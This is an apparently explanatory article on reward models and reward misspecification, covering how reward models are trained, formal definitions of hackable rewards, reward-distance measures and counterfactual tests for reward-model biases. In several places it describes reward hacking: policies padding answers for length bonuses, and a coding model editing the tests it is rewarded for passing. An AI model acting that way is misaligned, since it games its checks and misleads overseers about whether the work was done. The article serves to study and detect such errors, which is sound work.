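# Reward misspecification: how planted and real errors in reward models are found and studied

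## What a reward model is and why it is examined separately

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number meant to represent how good the response is. To train a language model, developers have it write responses, score them with the reward model, and make the high-scoring responses more likely. The language model being trained is called the "policy", a reinforcement learning term for any rule that assigns a probability to each possible action. If the scores differ systematically from what the developers want (reward misspecification), the policy can learn to score well without doing what they want (reward hacking).

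After its first training on web text, a language model only continues text. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base continues the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush's name, then fragments about gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, whose further training included human preferences, gives a two-sentence answer and stops. People can immediately tell which output is better, but nobody can write the difference as a formula, so developers collect people's comparisons of outputs and train a network on them.

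OpenAI trained InstructGPT in three steps, which it reused with small changes for ChatGPT. The model first learned to imitate about 10,000 example answers, most of them written by people. Annotators then compared responses to some 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained the reward model on their choices. Finally, the policy answered about 31,000 prompts and learned from the reward model's scores. Training recipes now have many more stages, but many still use a reward model to score the policy's answers.

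### Learning a score from comparisons

An annotator who picks the better of two responses supplies a choice, and the reward model has to supply a number. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula for contests between two items, connects them. If the reward model gives responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ the scores $r_1$ and $r_2$, the formula predicts that a judge will prefer $y_1$ with probability

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

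If two responses score 2.0 and 1.0, the gap is 1, and $\sigma(1) = 1/(1+0.368) \approx 0.73$, so the predicted chance that the judge picks the first response is 73%.

Training changes the network's weights to make the annotators' actual choices more probable. For each pair, it minimises $-\log \sigma(r_c - r_r)$, where $r_c$ is the score of the chosen response and $r_r$ is the score of the rejected one. In the example, this loss is 0.31 if the annotator chose the first response and 1.31 if they chose the second. In the second case, the gradient with respect to the score gap is 2.7 times as large, so training corrects the gap more strongly.

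Scores of 102 and 101 would have given the same 73%, because the formula uses only the difference between them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the whole procedure as logistic regression on score differences and warns against reading the raw score as an absolute measure of value. A score is meaningful only when compared with the score of another response to the same prompt, which is why so many tests of reward models use pairs of responses.

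The label on a pair also records only which response the annotator chose, not why. The network must learn from thousands of such labels what the chosen responses have in common. If they tend to be both more helpful and longer, a network that scores length will fit many of the labels about as well as one that scores helpfulness, and nothing in the loss distinguishes the two.

Most reward models begin as ordinary language models. The developer takes off the last layer, which turns the network's internal state into probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word), and puts in its place a layer that turns the state at the end of the response into one number. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes a reward model of this type built on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, a software library for analysing such networks, writes the last step as

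$$r = w_r^{\top} h_{\text{final}} + b_r,$$

where $h_{\text{final}}$ is the final internal state, a list of several thousand numbers, $w_r$ is a list of weights of the same length, and $b_r$ is a constant. Everything else in the network is inherited from the language model and then adjusted.

### From scores to a trained policy

If the policy did nothing but chase the score, it could drift into text that scores well and reads badly. The usual training objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

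$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $y$ the response, $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. The problem has an exact solution, which Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) use in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (they write $\beta$ for the reciprocal of the quantity here):

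$$\pi(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z_x}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right),$$

with $Z_x$ a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Real training only approximates this, but the formula shows how much weight a small gap can carry. Suppose the starting model writes the two responses from the example, with scores 2.0 and 1.0, equally often. At $\beta = 1$ the trained policy writes the first 2.7 times as often as the second. At $\beta = 0.1$ the ratio is about 22,000. A gap that stood for a 73% guess about one annotator's choice has become a near certainty in the policy's behaviour, and this happens whether the gap reflects quality or an accident of the training data.

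### Other forms of reward

A scorer trained on comparisons is one of several sources of reward now in use. Developers can also prompt an existing language model to act as the judge. Lambert reprints an early, widely copied prompt that tells the judge to ignore the responses' length, their order and the assistants' names. Its designers evidently expected these to cause errors. Some developers instead train a language model to write a critique and then derive a score from it. HelpSteer3-Preference reports that this failed with the 70-billion-parameter Llama model and worked only when training started from a model that already reasoned before answering.

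A rubric breaks the judgement into separate criteria. In one of Lambert's examples, the prompt asks for five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibit, and the rubric has ten entries. Some are hard rules (exactly five artifacts, each from a different culture and period), and others are softer principles, such as engaging language. A reader can inspect the criteria but still has to trust the grader, which is usually a language model. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) takes the idea furthest, building a reward from many separately scored behaviours whose weights developers can adjust. The paper leaves open whether such a reward stays reliable when a policy trains on its own fresh outputs under strong optimization pressure.

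For mathematics and code, a program can often check the answer, and Lambert treats training on such verifiable rewards as a separate stage. The program has no learned preferences, but if it checks only the final answer, it gives full reward to a solution that reached the right number by bad reasoning. These forms of reward can be combined. DeepSeek trained its R1 model at scale on checkable problems, then used both program checks and preference-based reward models in a final stage.

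### Why researchers look at the reward model itself

*Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, lists two ways to evaluate a reward: studying it directly, or training a policy on it and observing what the policy does. Christian and colleagues note that work on language models has focused mostly on the trained policy. Nadaf adds that researchers who do study reward models mostly test their outputs and rarely analyse their internals.

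The most practical reason to start with the reward model is that errors can be found before anyone trains a policy on it, a point Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) make in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*. Their method needs only the ability to submit text and read the score. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an error that was found after training. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, but OpenAI found the cause only after a later model, GPT-5.4, made the habit worse. A reward meant to encourage a playful "Nerdy" personality gave higher scores to outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" than to outputs without them in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training. The comparison was simple, and in principle somebody could have run it before the first policy was trained on that reward, if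 they had thought to check for the word "goblin".

A reward model is also easier to analyse than a policy. It outputs one number for a whole response, whereas a language model outputs a distribution over some 50,000 possible tokens at every step. Nadaf also notes that preference data already come in contrasting pairs, and that the weights $w_r$ fix in advance the direction along which the final state counts as good or bad. These properties make the analysis better posed, though still not easy.

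For interpretation, the main reason to examine a reward model separately is that a policy's behaviour mixes the errors of its reward with the effects of its own training. OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only to conversations with the Nerdy prompt. These conversations produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. During training, however, such mentions increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without the prompt. OpenAI's explanation is that the style transferred, and that developers then used model-written text containing goblins to train later models. Someone who examined only the policy would have inferred a much broader reward error than the one that existed.

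A reward model can also have an error that doesn't show in the trained policy's output. Wang and colleagues found that Skywork-V2-8B, a reward model with freely downloadable weights that led a public ranking when they wrote, often gives higher scores to responses with redundant spaces between words. On one batch of prompts, triple spacing raised the score by 0.41 on average. Under the formula for the trained policy with $\beta = 0.1$, that increase multiplies the odds of triple spacing by about 60. But if the starting model uses triple spacing in one answer out of a million, the trained policy would use it in about sixty out of a million, too few for anyone reading the output to notice. The error is still in the reward model, and training a policy that started with different habits might expose it.

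This programme is limited because the leading laboratories keep most of their reward models closed. Lambert observes that the developers of the most complex models have not released full details of their training. Outsiders can read OpenAI's account of the goblins but cannot repeat the comparison. Independent work therefore relies on open models, often of about 8 billion parameters, and it is unknown how far its findings apply to the reward models used for commercial systems.

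Some training methods also have no separate reward model to examine. Direct preference optimisation, the best known of them, adjusts the policy straight from the comparisons. A reward is still implicit in the result, since one can turn the formula for the trained policy around and read a score off the change in probabilities:

$$r(x,y) = c(x) + \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{after}}(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{before}}(y|x)},$$

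where $c(x)$ depends only on the prompt. Christian and colleagues used this to compare language models as if one were the reward-trained version of the other. The raw ratio gave them trouble, because tokens that neither model would ever write can show enormous differences, and they had to weight each token by how probable the models made it. An implicit reward of this kind also brings back the difficulty of the previous paragraphs, since it comes from the policy's behaviour and includes whatever else training did to the policy.

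### Six questions about an error

An instrument is any procedure that takes a reward model and returns a claim about it. It can be used to answer one or more of six questions, which are worth keeping separate because answering one often leaves the others open.

- Does an error exist? For Skywork-V2-8B and redundant spaces, Wang and colleagues answered this by comparing scores for responses that differed in little else.
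- What rule does it follow? The first description is often too narrow. On prompts about made-up events, Wang and colleagues' search returned a bias towards brief quotations from a named official. They then tried invented details in general and found that these raised the score by 2.52 on average, while a language model acting as judge preferred the version with the inventions only 16% of the time. The quotation was probably a special case.
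- Where in the network does the computation happen? Nadaf's library addresses this by splitting the score into contributions from each layer, and by swapping internal states between two responses to see whether the score moves.
- Where did the error come from? The comparisons are the obvious suspect, but Christian and colleagues describe two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data. To the question of what, in one word, is the greatest thing ever, the model built on Google's Gemma gave its top scores to variants of "Love", and the one built on Llama to variants of "Freedom".
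- Will a policy exploit it? Scores on a fixed set of test responses cannot settle this. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) proves it by constructing cases with identical reward functions and identical test results that differ only in the model from which training starts. Across those cases the same correction to the reward helps in some and does harm in others.
- Can developers remove it? *RewardExplainer* (2026) uses the biases it identifies to build corrective training data for the reward model. OpenAI deleted the offending reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but for GPT-5.5, already under way, it fell back on a written instruction in its coding tool.

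The errors in these examples are real, meaning that they arose unintentionally in ordinary training. Researchers also plant errors, because no one has a complete list of the errors that a detection method should find in a real reward model. Wang and colleagues searched Skywork-V2-8B for unknown biases and also injected artificial ones to see how many their search would recover.

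## What counts as a misspecified reward

Suppose that developers want nothing but correct answers, so the true reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The proxy reward, meaning the score that training actually uses, adds 0.002 for each of the answer's $n$ tokens:

$$r_{\text{proxy}} = r_{\text{true}} + 0.002\,n.$$

The proxy ranks a correct answer above a wrong one as long as the wrong one is less than 500 tokens longer, because $500 \times 0.002 = 1$. It therefore scores 100% on a benchmark where the two answers in each pair have similar lengths. But it gives 1.6 to a wrong answer of 800 tokens and 1.4 to a correct answer of 200. By the formula for the trained policy, training on the proxy at $\beta = 0.1$ would multiply the odds of that wrong answer against that correct one by 7.4, while training on the true reward would divide them by about 22,000.

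Almost anyone would call this proxy wrong, but it is harder to say why, and under one published definition it can count as correct.

### Wrong weight, wrong concept, wrong scope

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) sorts errors by how the proxy reward differs from the true reward. It illustrates the types with a traffic control example in which a policy drives some of the cars. The designers want short commutes and little acceleration, because acceleration adds to carbon emissions.

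In a misweighting, the proxy contains the right goals in the wrong proportions. If the penalty for acceleration is too small, the cars emit more carbon than the designers would accept. In an ontological error, the proxy measures the right idea by the wrong quantity, for example by rewarding high average speed instead of short commutes. Higher average speed usually means shorter commutes, but a policy can also raise it by holding a car on the ramp indefinitely so that highway traffic never slows to let it in, and the people in that car never get home. In an error of scope, the proxy measures the right thing in too few places. If a city monitors speeds only on highways, the policy can earn more reward by pushing congestion onto local streets.

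These categories suit rewards written as a list of terms. A learned reward model has no such list, and a single error can fit all three categories. The bonus for tokens is a misweighting if length should have a weight of zero. It is an ontological error if length stands in for thoroughness, and an error of scope if annotators compared only short answers, where the longer one was better. Choosing between these descriptions requires knowing where the error came from. The category also does not indicate how much damage to expect. When Pan and colleagues trained policies on nine such proxies, the true reward fell for five.

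A proxy can also leave out part of what people want. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, describe a recommendation system whose designers value four things equally: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The four compete for users' limited attention, so the model caps the sum of their squares at 100. An even split sets each to 5, for a total of 20. If the proxy counts only revenue and engagement, optimization raises those two to 7.07 each and drives the other two to their minimum. If that minimum is zero, the total falls to 14.1.

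Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can exceed any limit if the omitted goods can fall far enough and gains in one good cannot make up for unlimited losses in another. Their proof relies on the assumption that all the goods compete for a shared resource. This is reasonable for attention but less so for a written answer, which can be both polite and correct without making either worse.

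### Hackable pairs of rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define the problem by its effect on behaviour. Write $J_1(\pi)$ for the total reward that a policy $\pi$ earns on average under one reward function, and $J_2(\pi)$ for what it earns under another. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

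In other words, some change of policy raises the proxy reward and lowers the true one.

Their simplest example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each with a true value of 1. If the proxy rewards only the attic and the bedroom, the proxy and the true reward are an unhackable pair, because the proxy omits the kitchen but never ranks a worse set of rooms above a better one. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the pair is hackable, because the proxy ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more. Ignoring differences in value can also be harmless or harmful. A proxy that counts every room as 1 works if the true values are 1, 1.5 and 2. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the proxy ranks the attic and bedroom together, worth 2.5, above the kitchen alone, worth 3.

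This robot either cleans a room or doesn't, so it has only eight possible policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that a useful unhackable proxy exists for any finite set of policies that differ in what they do. A language model, however, assigns its outputs probabilities that can vary continuously. Their main theorem states that, over the set of all such policies, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value.

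The reason is that a policy's average reward is a linear function of how often the policy takes each action in each situation. Two different linear functions increase in different directions, so if a policy has room to change, some change will nearly always raise one and lower the other. The theorem also covers smaller sets of policies, such as those that come close to the best proxy score, as long as the set has some volume. The policies within a fixed distance of a reference model have volume too, so limiting how far a policy drifts from that model does not prevent the problem.

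In the length example, suppose the developers cap answers at 500 tokens, so that the proxy never scores a wrong answer above a correct one. The proxy can still rank a less accurate policy above a more accurate one. A policy that writes 100 tokens and is right 60% of the time has a true reward of 0.6 and a proxy reward of 0.8. A policy that writes 400 tokens and is right 50% of the time has a true reward of 0.5 and a proxy reward of 1.3. The proxy ranks the second policy higher because five extra tokens add as much to the proxy reward as one percentage point of accuracy.

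Hackability is too strict to be of much use as a test of whether a reward model has an error, since every learned reward that isn't equivalent to the true one fails it. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition may be too strict. They suggest relaxing it by ignoring pairs of policies whose true rewards differ by less than some threshold, or by weighting each pair by how likely training is to come across it. They also point out that the definition treats a policy with high true reward and low proxy reward the same as one with low true reward and high proxy reward, although the first is of little concern. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to come across a policy that solves climate change.

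They nevertheless conclude that learned rewards "cannot be safely optimized" and that developers should validate the resulting policy before using it. The advice to validate is sound, but the claim about safety goes further than the theorem, which proves that a harmful change of policy exists, not that training will find it.

### Whether the user gets what they expected

Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, define misspecification by what the user expects the agent to do, rather than by a true reward. The paper represents these expectations as limits on how often the agent visits certain states, such as never entering one state or reaching another at least sometimes. The user picks a reward that should produce this behaviour, given what they believe about the agent and its surroundings. The reward is misspecified if some policy that is optimal for it in the agent's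 actual surroundings breaks at least one expectation.

In one example, an agent can press one of two switches, one leading to a safe state and the other to an unsafe state. The user wants the safe state but is mistaken about which switch leads to it. Any reward that the user would accept as correct therefore makes the agent press the wrong switch. So there may be no single reward that is correct both for the task as the user understands it and for the task as it actually is. Something similar could happen to a developer who rewards a coding model for passing tests, mistakenly believing that the model cannot edit them. The reward would match the developer's intentions if that belief were true.

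In the length example, the policy that is optimal for the proxy writes correct answers of the greatest permitted length. Under this definition, the proxy is misspecified for a user who expected correct answers of reasonable length, but not for a user who expected only correctness. A weakness of the definition is that it considers only optimal policies. A policy that cannot yet solve a problem can still raise its proxy reward by adding tokens, so a real training run can produce long wrong answers even though the optimal policy produces none.

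A more practical definition for reward models, between hackability and expectation alignment, is that a difference between the proxy and the true reward is an error if it can change which behaviour training favours. "True reward" here means what the designers would want if they knew the facts. Applying this definition requires knowing which differences cannot change what training favours.

### Differences that are not errors

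*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves that adding a number that depends only on the prompt to a reward changes neither the predicted preferences nor the trained policy. If $r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + f(x)$, the gap in reward between two responses to a prompt stays the same, and so does the predicted preference. In the formula for the trained policy, the extra factor $\exp(f(x)/\beta)$ is the same for every response to the prompt, so the normalising constant cancels it. If a reward model gives all answers about tax law 5 points more than all answers about poetry, that difference is therefore not an error that affects training.

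Potential-based shaping is another harmless change, and it matters when a model receives reward during a response as well as at the end. Let $s$ be the current state, which for a language model is the text so far, $a$ the next token and $s'$ the resulting text. Shaping assigns every state a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and adds the change in potential to the reward at each step:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

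where $\gamma$ is a factor that discounts later rewards. *2D-DPO* (2024) applies the same rule to tokens, with $\gamma = 1$.

Suppose the potential is an estimate of the chance that an unfinished answer will turn out right. It is 0.3 at the prompt, 0.7 after a good first paragraph, and 0 when the answer ends. The steps then add $+0.4$ and $-0.7$, for a total of $-0.3$. Any other answer to this prompt would also total $-0.3$, because the intermediate potentials cancel and only the starting one remains. Shaping therefore shifts the total reward by an amount that depends only on the prompt, as long as all finished answers have the same potential. The bonus of 0.002 per token has the form of shaping with length as the potential, but finished answers differ in length, so the bonus does not cancel.

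*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave et al., 2020) defines two rewards as equivalent if they differ only by shaping and multiplication by a positive number. Equivalent rewards have the same optimal policies in every environment, which is a stronger condition than having the same optimal policy in one. For example, if a user ranks three outcomes A, B, C from best to worst and a learned reward ranks them A, C, B, an agent trained on either ranking goes to A. If A later becomes unavailable, the agent trained on the learned reward goes to C, the outcome the user likes least. Observing that agent while A was available would not have revealed the error.

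Multiplying the reward by a positive constant is harmless in ordinary reinforcement learning because it scales every policy's total reward by the same factor. But it matters when training penalises drift from a reference model. In the formula for the trained policy, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also gives, the reward appears only as $r/\beta$, so multiplying it by $\lambda$ has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by $\lambda$. With the scores of 2.0 and 1.0 from the earlier example and $\beta = 1$, training changes the odds by a factor of 2.7. Doubling the scores raises that factor to 7.4.

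A developer can undo a uniform change of scale by adjusting $\beta$. This doesn't work if the scale varies between prompts, for example if score gaps are twice as large on mathematics as on creative writing. No single value of $\beta$ then fits both, and training moves the policy further on mathematics even though the ranking of responses is correct everywhere.

### Measuring the distance between two rewards

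A measure of the distance between two rewards should ignore harmless differences and register the rest. Subtracting one set of scores from the other does neither. Doubling a reward can change its scores by any amount without changing how it ranks policies, while a tiny reward and its negative have nearly the same scores but rank all policies in opposite orders. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) explains that the right tool is a pseudometric, a distance that can be zero between functions that are not identical.

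Gleave and colleagues proposed EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which requires no trained policy. It begins by removing any shaping from each reward. Let $m(x)$ be the average reward for leaving state $x$ when the action and the next state are random draws from distributions that the researcher chooses, and let $\bar{m}$ be the average of $m$ over random states. The cleaned reward is

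$$C(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') - m(s) + \gamma\left(m(s') - \bar{m}\right).$$

If shaping had lowered every reward for leaving state $s$, it would have lowered $m(s)$ by the same amount, and the formula subtracts $m(s)$. EPIC then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two cleaned rewards over a chosen set of transitions, called the coverage distribution, and converts it to a distance:

$$D_{\text{EPIC}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

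The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

For a reward model that scores each response once, the cleaning step simply subtracts the average score for each prompt. In the length example, suppose that half of the responses to each prompt are correct and that length is unrelated to correctness. If lengths have a standard deviation of 100 tokens, the correlation between proxy and true reward is 0.93 and the EPIC distance is 0.19. At a standard deviation of 1,000 tokens, the correlation is 0.24 and the distance is 0.62. Both cases use the same proxy and true rewards and differ only in the test responses.

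Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance between the proxy and the true reward limits how much true reward is lost by optimising the proxy. This limit is proportional to a constant $K$, which is large if an optimal policy makes some transitions far more often than the coverage distribution does. If the test set leaves out something that the policy will write, no finite $K$ exists and the guarantee does not hold.

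*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that EPIC pairs states at random, so it queries a learned reward on transitions unlike those the reward was trained on, and the reward's values for them are inaccurate. In text, this would mean scoring the move from half of one answer to half of an unrelated one. The paper proposes an alternative, DARD, which uses information about which transitions are possible.

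Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, build the environment into the distance as well. Their procedure has three steps. A typical version first replaces each reward with

$$c(R)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}_{S'}\left[R(s,a,S') - V^{\pi}(s) + \gamma V^{\pi}(S')\right],$$

where $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the reward that some fixed policy $\pi$ expects to collect from state $s$ onwards, and $S'$ is the state that actually follows. The result measures how much better an action is than what $\pi$ does on average. The second step divides this function by its overall size, which removes the scale. The third measures an ordinary distance between the two results, such as the square root of the summed squared differences.

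The STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. A small distance guarantees a small worst-case loss, and a large distance guarantees that some change of policy raises the proxy reward but greatly lowers the true reward. Gleave and colleagues had observed that no distance can provide the second guarantee for every environment, because no policy loses anything in an environment where actions have no effect. STARC can provide this guarantee because it fixes the environment in advance.

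Skalse and colleagues compared EPIC and STARC on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments with 32 states. The correlation with the actual loss was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for the comparable version of STARC. With a different way of measuring size and distance, EPIC's correlation fell to 0.052. In a simulated robot arm, where they had to estimate distances from samples, the estimate was 0.90 for a reward and its shaped copy, although the real distance is zero, and 1.71 for a reward and its negative. The estimates put the pairs in the expected order but were too inaccurate to certify that two rewards were equivalent.

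Both distances ignore scale by design, but scale matters when a language model is trained with a penalty on drift, so two rewards at distance zero can still yield different trained policies. Both distances also require a true reward to compare with, which researchers rarely have unless they built it themselves, as in the length example. Gleave and colleagues suggest measuring distances among many learned rewards and trusting large clusters more, since several methods arrived at similar results. Such agreement is weak evidence when the reward models share a base model or preference data, because they can also share an error.

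### Why preferences cannot identify the true reward

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that several reward functions often fit the data equally well, even with infinite data, so collecting more comparisons may not identify the true reward. Some of this ambiguity is harmless, such as a shift in reward that depends only on the prompt.

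The scale of the scores is a bigger problem. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap between two scores depends only on how consistently annotators choose one response over the other. If 95% of them prefer the response without a spelling mistake, the gap is 2.9. If only 60% prefer the response without a dangerous dose of a medicine, because that error is harder to notice, the gap is 0.4. The fitted reward ranks the responses correctly in both cases, but the gaps reflect how visible each fault is, and training with a drift penalty will weight the faults as if the gaps measured their importance.

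Whether a reward is misspecified also depends on why annotators choose as they do. Inferring values from choices requires a model of how people choose, and Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that any such model will be at least partly wrong. If one annotator values length at 0.002 per token, and another values only correctness but is swayed by length to the same degree, their choices have identical probabilities. The proxy from the beginning of this section fits both annotators' choices perfectly, but it is the true reward for the first and a misspecified one for the second. More comparisons from either annotator would not help. A learner also can't safely infer values and habits together from the same choices by picking the simplest explanation, because this always admits degenerate solutions, according to a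 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that Skalse and Abate cite.

In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) study what happens when the learner is wrong about which options a person considered. Suppose a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts in bright packaging because they never noticed the cheaper, larger one beside it. If a robot assumes the shopper saw both, it infers that they like bright packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. In simulations, some of these mistakes did no harm on average, but in the worst cases the robot inferred the opposite of the person's actual preferences.

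Freedman and colleagues tested demonstrations, and the parallel with comparisons is imperfect because an annotator sees both responses. But an annotator who doesn't check either proof is in effect choosing between a long proof and a short one. A learner that assumes the annotator judged the mathematics will reward length as if it were correctness.

### When length is a sign of quality

In the length example, length is worth nothing by assumption, but in real data it often carries some information. Suppose that a reward model cannot distinguish valid hard proofs from invalid ones, and that 70% of the long proofs in its training data are valid but only 50% of the short ones. The best estimate of the true reward is then 0.7 for a long proof and 0.5 for a short one. A reward model that gives long proofs an extra 0.2 therefore predicts the true reward better than one that ignores length.

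A policy trained on these scores can collect the extra 0.2 by padding short proofs, which does not make them valid. The estimate was accurate for the proofs that people compared, but it is wrong for the proofs that the policy writes. Optimising a reward changes the distribution, so Skalse and colleagues, in *STARC*, do not accept accuracy on a test set as sufficient evidence about the reward. A partly informative feature may therefore cause no error on the audit distribution but a serious one on the policy-induced distribution.

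If writing out the intermediate steps helps a policy reach the right answer, a bonus for length partly rewards something that causes correctness. To distinguish useful length from padding, a researcher has to test whether the reward model still gives higher scores to longer answers when correctness stays the same, and whether the policy's longer answers are right more often. Even then, someone has to decide whether length is worth anything for its own sake.

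People will disagree about what counts as a misspecified reward. Given the same two answers, a student who wants every step of a solution and a company that pays by the token could prefer different ones, and both would be right about what they want. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, argues from economic theory that when objectives vary between users or change over time, it is generally better to train a model to predict accurately and apply preferences afterwards, because training on one fixed weighting discards distinctions that no later step can restore. The argument depends on technical conditions about how training responds to its objective, and it can reverse when applying their own preferences is too much work for users, as it surely would be for many chatbot users. But it shows that giving no bonus for length is also a choice made on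 users' behalf, in this case one that suits the company better than the student.

In practice, the developer usually decides what counts as a misspecified reward by telling annotators or an automated judge what to ignore. The judge prompt that Lambert reprints, for example, includes an instruction to ignore length. Researchers who study an open reward model from outside often have no such instruction. Many of them ask another language model which response is better, but that model may also favour long answers.

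## Testing a reward model for a suspected error

Suppose a developer suspects that a reward model scores answers higher for ending with "Hope this helps!". The quickest check is to compare the average scores of answers with and without the phrase. But answers with the phrase may also be longer, friendlier or more often correct, so the averages could differ greatly even if the reward model ignored the phrase.

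Researchers therefore build counterfactual pairs, in which two responses to the same prompt differ, as nearly as possible, only in the attribute under test. They describe the attribute precisely enough that someone can check whether a response has it. They then collect prompts and sample responses, and have a language model rewrite each response to add or remove the attribute while changing nothing else. Finally they score both versions and average the differences. Wang and colleagues call this average the bias strength of the reward model $R$ towards the attribute $A$:

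$$R(A) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{i}\left[R(x, y^{i}_{A=1}) - R(x, y^{i}_{A=0})\right].$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $i$ numbers the pairs for that prompt, and $y_{A=1}$ and $y_{A=0}$ are the versions of the answer with and without the attribute. If adding "Hope this helps!" changes the scores of three answers by $+0.6$, $-0.1$ and $+0.4$, the bias strength is the average, 0.3.

A score gap of 0.3 can be large for one reward model and small for another, because each has its own scale. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) compared scores for sentences about people in various occupations that differed only in the pronoun. The average size of the gap per occupation was 0.002 for one reward model and 27 for another, and they attributed the 27 to that model's scale rather than to an unusually strong bias. To compare reward models, they counted how often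 each version scored higher.

### Deciding whether a preference is an error

A positive bias strength shows only that the reward model favours the attribute, and a good reward model would have a positive bias strength for correctness. Wang and colleagues therefore show the same pairs to a judge, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They write $J(A)$ for the share of pairs in which the judge picks the version with the attribute, counting a tie as half. They define the attribute as a bias if

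$$R(A) > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad J(A) < 0.5.$$

This definition uses the judge in place of the true reward. If the judge and the reward model both wrongly favor, say, confident-sounding answers, then $J(A)$ is above 0.5 and the test misses a real error. If only the judge is biased, the test reports an error where the reward model is correct.

Wang and colleagues expect the choice of judge to matter little as long as the judge is capable and broadly shares human values. They also removed by hand any candidate attributes that people would not find undesirable, and they print sample pairs for readers to check. Their case that the remaining attributes are undesirable is convincing for triple spaces between words, but less so for advising users who believe a conspiracy theory to see a mental health professional if the topic distresses them. In one sample pair, the rewrite adds this advice to a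 bare "I can't help with that", and sensible people could prefer either response.

The rule also compares an average with a frequency, which can cause a false positive. Suppose that adding an attribute lowers the reward by 1 in 60% of pairs and raises it by 2 in the other 40%. The bias strength is $+0.2$. A judge that agreed with the reward model on every pair would pick the attribute 40% of the time, so the rule would still report a bias. Counting how often the reward model prefers the attribute, as is done for the judge, would avoid this.

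### What the rewriter changes by accident

Language models told to change one attribute of a text usually change others too. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4o nearly always corrects typos, whatever attribute it is told to change. If the reward model gives lower scores to text with typos, the test counts the gain from correcting them as an effect of the attribute.

Suppose that a reward model adds 0.2 to the reward for an attribute and 0.5 for the general polish that the rewriter introduces. If the original response has neither and the rewrite has both, the rewrite's reward is $0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7$ higher, which makes the attribute's effect look three and a half times as large as it is. If the original has the attribute and the rewriter removes it, the rewrite loses 0.2 for the attribute but gains 0.5 for the polish, so the attribute seems to lower the reward by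 0.3.

The solution is to rewrite twice. After adding the attribute, the rewriter takes it out again, and the researcher compares the two rewrites and ignores the original. Both rewrites have the polish, so it cancels and the difference is 0.2. If $\text{Re}(y, 1)$ is the rewriter's version of response $y$ with the attribute and $\text{Re}(y, 0)$ is its version without it, the estimate for a response that starts without the attribute is

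$$\delta = R\big(x, \text{Re}(y,1)\big) - R\big(x, \text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,1),0)\big).$$

If a response has the attribute, the rewriter removes it and then restores it. RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator) averages the differences in reward between the two rewrites over the whole dataset. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost only about $60.

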